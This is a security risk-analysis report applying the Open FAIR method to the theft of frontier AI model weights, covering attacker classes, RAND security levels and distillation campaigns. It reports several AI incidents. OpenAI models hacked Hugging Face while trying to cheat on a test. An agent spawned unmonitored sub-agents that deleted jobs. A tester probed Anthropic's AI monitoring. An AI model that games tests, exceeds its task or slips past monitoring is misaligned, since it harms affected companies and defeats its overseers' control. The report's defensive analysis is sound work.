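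A criminal group that steals weights has to turn them into money. It can demand a ransom or look for a buyer, but the buyer would need expensive hardware to run the model and some assurance that the file is genuine. Passwords and billing details are easier to use or sell, and the group behind the first Fireworks breach took both. Reaching well-guarded weights would also take more work than stealing such data from a less careful company. The probability of action therefore seems fairly low for most criminal groups, though it could rise quickly if a buyer offered enough money in advance.

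Theft may take an employee very little effort. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding got thousands of pages out of Google's network. An employee can also expect to build a career on what they steal. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and China Money Network reports that he founded a company while still employed at Google.

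Employees probably face the greatest personal risk, because the victim knows their names and can usually have them prosecuted. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison for each trade secret count, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding's sentence of less than a year for all seven counts may weaken that deterrent, but only for employees who had expected a harsher sentence.

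A state may value the weights far more than either. *AI Security Priorities* warns that adversaries who steal them could wipe out years of technological advantage. The thief could also remove safeguards built into the weights and distribute an unrestricted version. Stealing the weights takes great effort, but an intelligence service already employs people to do this kind of work, so adding one more target would take it less effort than it would take a newcomer.

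Getting caught has different consequences for a state. Its officers can often work from their own country, out of reach of the victim's police, but the state itself risks exposure, retaliation and the loss of whatever method it used. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including his company and an investment firm. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their debt. Such a penalty could hurt a start-up that wants foreign capital, but an intelligence service does not depend on American investors.

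It therefore seems reasonable to assume that the most capable states mount at least one campaign a year against each leading developer. This is a judgement based on motive and opportunity, because there is no public count of such campaigns. Most of the uncertainty about how often thefts occur then comes from the other factor in the frequency branch, the chance that a campaign succeeds.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

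Much of the recent public evidence about motive concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the companies sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in campaigns dating back to at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

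The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the companies gained access. They describe requests spread across many accounts and resellers, systems that automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one, and attempts to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had reported in February that three of the six companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An analyst could count this activity as three threat events, about 24,000 or more than 16 million, depending on whether the unit is a campaign, an account or an exchange.

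China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, saying that they have no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral method developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to a translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. In another statement, the ministry argued that Chinese models come out very close to the release dates of frontier American ones and lead in some abilities. This is a fair argument against the idea that Chinese companies only copy, since nobody can distil a model before they have access to it. It doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, and a company could still have distilled an earlier version.

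Distillation falls outside the weight-theft scenario, but these campaigns could raise or lower the estimated probability that a rival would try to steal the weights.

A lower estimate may be justified because a thief gains only what a cheaper method cannot provide. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies consider distillation a way to acquire a model's abilities in less time and at lower cost. As an invented example, if a model's abilities are worth $1 billion to a rival and distillation captures 70% of that value for $10 million, stealing the weights would add at most $300 million. The rival would have to weigh that gain against a harder operation and a greater risk of criminal charges.

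The case for a higher estimate is that companies would not maintain thousands of false accounts unless they valued what they got from them. If the agencies' account is right, demand is strong enough to survive repeated blocking. But this is mainly evidence of value. It is much weaker evidence that the same companies would break into a data centre or bribe an engineer, because sending queries under a false name probably carries far less legal risk. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, doubted that the US government's plan to counter distillation would frighten Chinese AI companies. If so, the risk of being caught does little to discourage distillation, but an analyst can infer little from that about whether it would discourage the same companies from breaking in.

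The lower estimate is more convincing for a commercial rival, at least while distillation remains possible, but less so for an intelligence service. Distillation works only on models that answer outside queries, and the imitation it produces may have different weaknesses from the original. A state still needs the weights if it wants an unreleased model or wants to study exactly how a deployed one can fail.

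Better defences against distillation could also increase the incentive to steal weights. The agencies recommend thorough detection and altered answers for suspected distillers. If these measures work, rivals lose the cheaper method and the weights become more valuable to them. Open FAIR assumes that its factors are independent, so the calculation will not include this effect automatically. An analyst who credits a developer with better protection against distillation should also consider raising the probability of action in the weight-theft scenario.

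## Threat capability and resistance strength as percentiles

If a capable state mounts one campaign a year against a developer, the expected number of thefts a year equals the vulnerability, which is the chance that the campaign succeeds. The Open Group describes two ways to estimate vulnerability, by counting past successes or by comparing the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences.

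### Counting successes or comparing strengths

Analysts can estimate vulnerability by counting the share of threat events that become loss events, so one theft in 50 attempts gives 2%. They can also estimate it as Pr(TCap > RS), the probability that threat capability (the attacker's skill, time and resources) exceeds resistance strength.

For frontier weights, the best available count would probably include only failed attacks. If a developer's staff have detected and defeated ten campaigns and know of no successful one, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on vulnerability of 26%, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 5%. So the true figure could be about one in four, even if the staff notice every theft. The campaigns they detected may also have come from weaker attackers than the ones they missed.

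Counting also can't predict the effect of a control that the company hasn't bought yet. Comparing threat capability with resistance strength can, but only if both are measured on the same scale.

### The rope and the missing unit of force

The Open Group explains resistance strength by comparing a control to a rope. A rope has a strength rating in pounds per square inch, which stays the same whether someone hangs ten pounds from it or 2,000. The rating applies only to a weight pulling along the rope and does not measure how well the rope resists fire. Similarly, antivirus software does not stop an employee from committing fraud. The analyst therefore has to estimate capability and resistance for a particular route of attack.

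The Open Group acknowledges that security has no scale of force as well defined as pounds per square inch, so it ranks attackers by percentile. An attacker at the 99th percentile is more capable than one at the 50th. In the standard's example, a password might have a resistance strength at the 80th percentile while the attackers are around the 90th, so they would probably crack it.

Percentiles rank attackers but don't show how much their capabilities differ. A rope rated at 1,000 pounds per square inch is twice as strong as one rated at 500, but an attacker at the 99th percentile may be almost identical to one at the 98th or may have a hundred times the budget. The FAIR Institute therefore describes threat capability as an abstract measurement, not an empirical one. An attacker ranked above the defences always succeeds and one ranked below always fails, so luck can affect the result only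 through the width of the ranges.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), which includes a FAIR case study of the casino company MGM Resorts, uses a logistic function for a smoother comparison. An attacker exactly as strong as the defences succeeds half the time, and the attacker's odds improve steadily as its advantage grows. This is more realistic, but the study measures neither capability nor resistance. It derives a success probability of 0.739 from a scoring system for the severity of software flaws, then works backwards to a gap between capability and resistance of ln(0.739/0.261), or about 1.04. The gap therefore adds no information to the probability. An analyst with a well-supported probability of success can use it directly and ignore capability and resistance.

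### A worked comparison at the top of the scale

Suppose an analyst places state attackers between the 95th and 100th percentiles of all attackers, with every value in that range equally likely. The analyst is unsure how strong the developer's defences are, so they try three ranges, again with every value within each range equally likely. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Resistance strength, percentile range | Midpoint | Vulnerability |
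|---|---|---|
| 90 to 98 | 94 | 0.89 |
| 94 to 99 | 96.5 | 0.68 |
| 96 to 100 | 98 | 0.40 |

FAIR software would find these values by Monte Carlo simulation, but with ranges this simple, the analyst can work out the answer by hand. In the middle row, the attack fails only if all of the following are true:

- Resistance is above 95, because no state attacker ranks lower than that. This covers four of the range's five points, so the probability is 0.8.
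- Capability is below 99, because resistance never goes higher. This also has a probability of 0.8.
- Resistance is the higher of the two. Both now lie between 95 and 99, with every value equally likely, so the probability is 0.5.

The attack therefore fails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 and succeeds with probability 0.68.

If attackers mount one campaign a year, the top row implies a theft about every 13 or 14 months and the bottom row implies one every two and a half years, although the midpoints of the two resistance ranges are only four points apart. To find out which row applies, a developer would have to test its defences against attackers known to rank at the 94th, 96th and 98th percentiles, and nobody has such a ranking. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A ranking based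 on public cases would therefore omit much of what the strongest attackers can do.

Small changes in the percentiles affect vulnerability much less in the middle of the scale than near the top. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* gives a FAIR example in which cybercriminals range from the 20th to the 80th percentile and the defences from the 10th to the 30th. If all values in each range are equally likely, vulnerability is about 0.96, and raising the defences by one point lowers it only to 0.95. In the middle row of the table, the same change raises the defences to between 95 and 100 and lowers vulnerability from 0.68 to 0.50.

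The difference comes from how widely the attackers' capability is spread. If it is spread evenly over 60 percentile points, a one-point change in resistance can change vulnerability by at most 1/60, or less than two percentage points, but if it is spread evenly over five, the same change can shift vulnerability by up to 20 percentage points. All the serious state attackers are in the top few percentiles, so the vulnerability estimate depends on differences that nobody can measure.

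### Which attackers the percentile refers to

The Open Group defines the threat capability percentile in two ways. O-RT's table of factors ranks an attacker "within a Threat Community", while O-RA ranks the attacker among all "potential attackers". Like O-RA, the FAIR Institute ranks attackers against the whole population, and a particular group might fall between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 potential attackers, the best 50 are state teams. A developer's defences would stop the weakest 30 state teams and all 950 other attackers. Their resistance strength is therefore at the 98th percentile of all attackers but at the 60th percentile of state teams. Vulnerability to state teams is 40%, because 20 of the 50 would succeed. Either scale gives this result if the analyst uses it for both threat capability and resistance strength.

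Mixing the scales produces absurd answers, which can differ fiftyfold even when colleagues agree about the attackers and the defences. If one colleague follows O-RT and spreads the state teams from 0 to 100, while another follows O-RA and puts the defences at 98, vulnerability comes out at 2%. If they swap standards, putting the teams between 95 and 100 and the defences at 60, it comes out at 100%.

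An analyst who ranks everyone together also has to decide who counts as a potential attacker. Adding 9,000 amateurs to the 1,000 would move the state teams to between the 99.5th and 100th percentiles, and the same defences to the 99.8th. An analyst who updated the state teams' percentiles but left the defences at 98 would wrongly conclude that every state attack succeeds.

For weight theft, ranking state teams only against each other seems better. It spreads them across the whole scale and leads the analyst to ask how many of them the defences would stop. But each threat community then needs its own resistance figure, so a developer could not use one number for its defences against both spies and criminals. The evidence about state teams would be just as thin on either scale.

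### The warning against fixing on the worst case

The Open Group warns analysts against considering only the most capable attacker. Members of a threat community differ in ability, so the chance of facing the most capable one is less than 100% and may be remote. An analyst who considers only the worst case is, in the standard's terms, thinking about what is possible instead of probable.

This advice treats each attacker as a random draw from a large group. That suits a shop that hundreds of criminals attack each year, because most of them will be ordinary and defences designed for the most capable would waste money. A frontier developer, however, may face a few known intelligence services that choose their targets deliberately.

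Suppose three services each run one campaign a year, and the developer's defences reliably stop two of them but never the third. Drawing an attacker at random gives a vulnerability of one in three, so three campaigns produce an average of one theft a year, which is correct. But a simulation that draws the attacker independently for each campaign would also show a 30% chance of a year with no theft, because (2/3)^3 is about 0.30, when in fact the third service succeeds every year. The average also hides the fact most relevant to the security budget, that further spending against the two weaker services would prevent no thefts.

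The warning still partly applies, because even the best services don't put their full effort into every target. RAND's highest class of attack covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most, and RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year in the next class down. The uncertainty is therefore about a state's priorities, so an analyst can estimate the probability that the state gives one developer's weights top priority, and put that operation in a separate scenario from the state's routine espionage.

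### RAND's five classes of operation

RAND's 2024 report on weights sorts attacks by the resources behind them, in five classes of operational capacity (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions for research secrets:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
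| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various relevant professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
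| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits, and each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations, so one state can run both OC4 and OC5 attacks.

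An analyst can compare figures in people, months and dollars with outside evidence. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. One OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would exceed a year of that spending, so North Korea could probably afford few of them. A 97th-percentile rating for North Korea would not support that inference. The OC classes also separate attackers at the top of the scale, where the budget limit rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5.

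Money is still an imperfect measure of a state's strength. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop, so another attack costs far less than developing the capability did. The definitions account for this by including existing infrastructure, but "vast infrastructure" is harder to measure than a budget.

The main drawback of replacing percentiles with classes is that an analyst can no longer calculate Pr(TCap > RS), and has to estimate directly how likely an OC4 operation is to defeat these particular defences. RAND's matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, set out the protection needed against each class, but not an attacker's probability of success.

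RAND's experts rated the feasibility of 38 attack methods for each class, on a scale from one to five. These scores can't be used as estimates of vulnerability, because they are for an average technology company with basic security, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft later fails. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each class, the kind of worst case the Open Group warns about. The attackers who matter most, OC4 and OC5, are again the hardest to assess, because the experts agreed much less about them than about the lower classes.

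RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways. The scale is least informative for research secrets. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for OC1 attackers. Those routes depend mainly on the developer's mistakes, so ranking attackers by skill is of little use for estimating how often these routes would work.

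For model weights, the classes are most useful for defining scenarios. For example, an analyst might estimate that a developer faces one OC4 campaign a year with a 20% chance of success, and a 5% chance each year of an OC5 operation that would succeed 80% of the time. These illustrative figures give 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 expected thefts a year. The probabilities are still judgements, but a security expert can argue about what 100 people could achieve in a year with $10 million much more easily than about whether an attacker belongs at the 97th or 98th percentile.

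### How AI weakens a defence that has not changed

A control's resistance strength percentile falls when attackers improve, even if the control itself doesn't change. A control that stops 800 of 1,000 potential attackers is at the 80th percentile. If new AI tools enable 500 of those 800 to defeat it, it drops to the 30th percentile.

Two RAND studies from 2026 come close to measuring this effect, because they used the same hacking challenges with different AI tools. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom could use AI models from 2025. The AI mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder challenges.

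A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run its own programs. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and its supervisors did little more than deal with stalled processes. Challenges that had defeated technically trained people were therefore well within an OC1 budget. But no defenders were trying to detect or stop the agent, so the result is better evidence about unpatched systems than about a guarded network.

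The trend is steep on other tests too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years of human experience. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long they take human experts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase each year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. Again, the test systems had no active defenders.

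OpenAI reported that in July 2026 two of its models, one of them unreleased, autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The attack relied on previously unknown flaws in both companies' systems, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI argues that earlier tests had already given good reason to expect frontier models to be this capable with their safeguards disabled. The incident weakens the objection that such abilities appear only in artificial tests, although it does not establish that an AI agent could steal well-guarded weights. Some of the flaws were in a frontier developer's own systems.

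The incident also illustrates a problem with using time to classify attackers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the models needed only hours for an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks. Axios also cites a Reuters report of hacking that lasted for days, so it is unclear exactly how much time the models saved. RAND limits OC2 to several weeks of one professional's work, but it wrote its definitions in 2024 and does not say what tools the professional has. An analyst could keep the definitions constant by assuming 2024 tools. A criminal whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals with those tools would then count as OC3.

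AI also makes capable attackers harder to identify by their methods. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the company's maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. They stood out because they had built software around an AI agent so that it could link the stages of an attack by itself. An analyst who ranked attackers by number of techniques would have placed this group too low.

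If AI helped every attacker equally, their ranking would not change. States would remain between the 95th and 100th percentiles, but the percentile of an unchanged defence would fall, and an analyst who checked only threat capability would miss this. In the earlier example, moving the strongest defences down two points, from 96–100 to 94–98, raises vulnerability from 0.40 to 0.78.

AI may instead help weaker attackers more than it helps states, which already employ experts. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argues that many security programmes implicitly assume skilled attackers are scarce. If that scarcity ends, criminal groups could make attempts that previously only states could make. The developer would then have to raise its estimates for the criminal scenario even if the state scenario stayed the same.

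Restrictions on access to the strongest models have slowed this spread. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the relevant abilities to approved users, and that models with public weights did not yet have them. In tests, the hacking ability of one public-weight model, GLM 5.2, was close to that of models released four to seven months earlier by developers that restrict access. Epoch cautions that the newest models had made an unusually large leap, so the lag could be longer this time. Theft could shorten the lag, because a state that stole the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities could use that model in its next attack. A successful theft from one developer could therefore raise the threat capability that every other developer faces.

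Defenders use the same models. Epoch thinks this had mainly helped security up to July, because companies had been finding and fixing many more serious flaws. A frontier developer also has access to its own best model before any outsider does, unless someone steals it. Its resistance strength could therefore rise or fall with each generation of models, and a year-old estimate may be wrong even if the developer's controls and the list of likely attackers are unchanged.

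## Evidence on how strongly AI developers resist theft

A developer cannot measure its own resistance strength directly, so an analyst has to infer it from other evidence. The Open Group's O-RA places measurements on a spectrum from subjective to objective. For example, a random employee's guess at how many laptops the company loses each year is subjective, and the IT department's records are much less subjective. A security chief's unsupported confidence that the weights are safe is roughly as subjective as the employee's guess. Better evidence would include the number of people who can read the whole weight file, how fast data can leave the network that holds it, and how long a hired team of testers needs to reach it. Impartial observers could agree on these figures. The figures don't give the probability that a theft campaign succeeds, which the FAIR calculation needs, but they limit what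 an analyst can reasonably claim.

Outsiders rarely see such figures, and have to work with ratings, company statements and a few tests.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known ratings use the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that RAND proposed in its 2024 report on weights. Each level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number:

| Level | Attacks that a developer at this level can probably stop |
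|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND wrote a benchmark, or list of security measures, for each level. The SL3 benchmark, for example, includes interfaces that let people and programs use the weights but not copy them. An auditor can check whether a company has these measures, but it is much harder to check whether they would stop the attackers in question. For that, the benchmarks depend mainly on RAND's interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

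RAND's June 2024 revision did not change its proposed security levels, but attackers have changed considerably since then. A company that met the SL3 benchmark in 2024 and has kept the same defences may no longer be able to stop the criminal groups of late 2026, because those groups now have AI agents. An analyst who uses a rating should therefore ask whether the reviewer checked the 2024 list of measures or judged the defences against current attackers.

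The 38 attack methods that RAND's experts scored, which RAND calls attack vectors, fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as recruiting an employee

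RAND listed a vector if it found evidence that someone had used the vector successfully in a real attack on a digital system, if several experts testified to such attacks that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely to work. The list is therefore good evidence that each vector exists, but not necessarily that anyone has used it against an AI company.

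The feasibility scores for each attacker class are weaker evidence. Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's tentative scores and debated them at in-person workshops. Each published score is a rough, rounded average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. A score may therefore reflect the opinions of a few people, and those who didn't comment on it may have either agreed with it or not known enough to judge.

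### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

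Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection, and it should make an analyst less sure of the rating, but it does not show that the rating is too low. An outside reviewer can miss a forgotten server with a copy of the weights on it as easily as a control that the company has not disclosed.

The dispute hardly matters for the scenario of theft by a state, because even a company fully at SL3 is not expected to stop a state's standard operations. It matters far more for the criminal scenario, because a developer at SL3 can probably keep out a well-funded criminal group, while one just below SL3 may have a single gap that lets the group in.

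Other sources give similar ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies' security as roughly equivalent to SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. This agreement gives the ratings some support, but few people know enough to judge, and the sources may be repeating the same few opinions. O-RA warns that results cannot be more precise than their inputs, so if an analyst converts "about SL3" into "the 97.5th percentile", most of that precision is invented.

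### What Anthropic says its safeguards do not cover

Anthropic has its own standard with a confusingly similar name, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its report on introducing the standard, Anthropic describes the security measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the limits of these protections. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they cover cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently protects against such attackers.

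A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so Anthropic's statement about itself is probably the best public evidence of how well it can resist theft by states. Its statement about other developers deserves less weight because Anthropic presumably has not inspected their internal systems, the same fault it finds with RAND's reviews.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is also relevant to the disputed rating, because RAND intended SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. If the insiders Anthropic excludes are the kind RAND had in mind, "just below SL3" would be a reasonable description. The company's stated aims are higher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that its current safeguards policy requires protection against insider threats and names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. However, an analyst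 should estimate resistance from the defences a company has now rather than the ones it recommends.

The August appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, two-party approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats and didn't reveal which six controls they apply to. The redactions are understandable, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers, but they leave an outside analyst knowing very little about how well the controls work. The company's own analyst can read the unredacted version and should be able to give a narrower range.

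### What a successful break-in proves

In September 2026, three researchers in India broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. They worked for Hacktron, a small security firm, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers reached OpenAI's private code.

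The case is direct evidence of how well OpenAI protects its private code, which may contain research secrets, but only indirect evidence of how well it protects its weights. A developer would normally keep weights behind further defences.

A successful test sets an upper limit on resistance. If three people can reach an asset by some route, that route's resistance is no higher than their capability, regardless of the company's policies. A team of three falls well within RAND's OC3 class, which a developer at SL3 should be able to stop. If the same route had led to the weights, it would have been strong evidence against an SL3 rating. The limit applies only to the day of the test, because the company can then close the route. The flaw remains useful evidence afterwards, since a company that missed one flaw of this kind may well have missed others.

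A failed test proves much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a criminal group could find some route to the weights, and that a team of testers would find such a route half the time if it existed. If the testers find nothing, the probability that a route exists becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67.

After a security test finds no usable route to the weights, the analyst should still think it more likely than not that one exists. Three such tests would lower that probability to 33% if each had an independent chance of finding the route. Tests by the same team with the same methods are not independent, and a test that excludes bribery or physical entry provides no evidence about either.

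Another limitation of bug bounties is that the company usually doesn't learn about researchers who tried and gave up. One report a year could come from two serious attempts or two thousand, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. A bounty with no reports may only mean that skilled people had better-paid work elsewhere. Hired testers are more useful here because the company knows how many there were, how long they worked and where they started.

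Tests that start from inside can also reveal more. A member of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own use of AI. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The test is relevant to the scenario in which a model copies the weights itself, although it did not target the weights. It also gives some idea of what a knowledgeable insider might find in that time.

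### Four kinds of control

The Open Group sorts controls into four categories according to the factor each one changes. An AI developer might use controls such as these:

| Category | Factor it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Contact frequency | Separating the network that holds the weights, so that most compromised machines cannot connect to it |
| Deterrent | Probability of action | Logging each employee's access to the weights, and telling employees about the logs |
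| Vulnerability | Vulnerability | Requiring two people to approve access, so that one stolen login is not enough |
| Responsive | Loss magnitude | Revoking a stolen key and finding out what the thief used it for |

Strictly, only vulnerability controls raise resistance strength. Most of the ten controls Anthropic lists are vulnerability or avoidance controls. Only central monitoring has an obvious use as a responsive control.

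This emphasis makes sense, because responsive controls do little once a thief has copied the weights. Restoring from backups, a standard response to many attacks, doesn't help because the developer still has its own copy. Changing passwords can prevent another theft but doesn't undo the first. A court order might stop a company from selling access to the stolen model, but it will not make a foreign intelligence service delete the weights.

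An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how well a developer can respond when someone steals access to a model rather than its weights. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. An outside tip alerted the company, which contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody accessed the weights, and the contractors could no longer use the models once Anthropic cut off the key.

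But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them. If the flaw had exposed the weights file instead, a thief could have finished copying it long before the tip arrived, and the 90-minute response would have recovered nothing. A fast response is poor evidence of resistance to theft unless the company also detects thefts quickly.

Another incident suggests that Anthropic might not notice a theft of model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that the company's monitoring did not cover. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, and copying a file does not cause such visible damage.

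Detection can still prevent a theft if copying is slow. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits outbound traffic from its servers to one megabit per second. Copying the whole file would take about 185 days, or 19 days if the thief first compressed it to a tenth of its size, and security staff would have that long to notice. If they stop the transfer before the thief has a usable copy, no loss event occurs, so in FAIR terms the monitoring has lowered vulnerability. An analyst who also credits it with reducing the loss from the same theft has counted the benefit twice.

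### The easiest route sets the resistance

An attacker needs only one route to the weights. Suppose there are four routes to a developer's weights, with illustrative resistance strengths at the 99th, 97th, 95th and 70th percentiles. An attacker at the 80th percentile can get in by the weakest route, although the average of just over 90 suggests otherwise. Spending a large sum to raise the third route from 95 to 99 would improve the average without making the weights any harder to steal.

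Controls along a single route combine differently, because the attacker has to defeat all of them. If the weakest route also required a second person's approval, and only attackers above the 95th percentile could get around that, the route's resistance would rise from 70 to about 95. The analyst should therefore rate each route by its strongest control, then rate the developer by its weakest route. This is a simplification, since an attacker who is good at breaking software may be bad at recruiting employees, and not every attacker will find the weakest route.

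Using probabilities instead of percentiles leads to a similar warning. If each of RAND's nine categories offered an attacker an independent 3% chance of success, a developer could look well defended in every category, but an attacker who tried all nine would still succeed about 24% of the time (1 − 0.97^9 ≈ 0.24).

The weakest route is often one the developer had not considered. Anthropic admitted in August that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the contractors obtained their key through such a platform. Growth also adds routes. Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computing power at providers whose security varies. If ten providers hold copies of the weights, the company's resistance to theft may depend on the least careful one.

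RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both copies leaked from outside the company, after Meta shared its model with approved researchers and Mistral gave its model to an early customer. Neither leak required a break-in, so they do not contradict the lack of confirmed weight thefts. But both count as loss events under the definition used here, because usable copies reached places the developers had not approved. A developer that gives copies to partners should include a separate scenario for leaks by trusted recipients, even if its own servers are well secured.

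### Why research secrets resist less

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, the design that engineers choose before training. Weights can take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people have to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run efficiently.

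A limit on outbound data can strongly resist the theft of a large file but provide almost no resistance to the theft of a small one. A limit that would make stealing a two-terabyte file take 185 days would let out a 50-kilobyte document describing a training method in less than half a second.

The chance of a leak also rises with the number of people with access. Suppose each person has the same independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking an asset, whether through dishonesty, carelessness or a stolen login. If 20 people can copy the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2%. If 200 people know a training method, the chance is about 18%.

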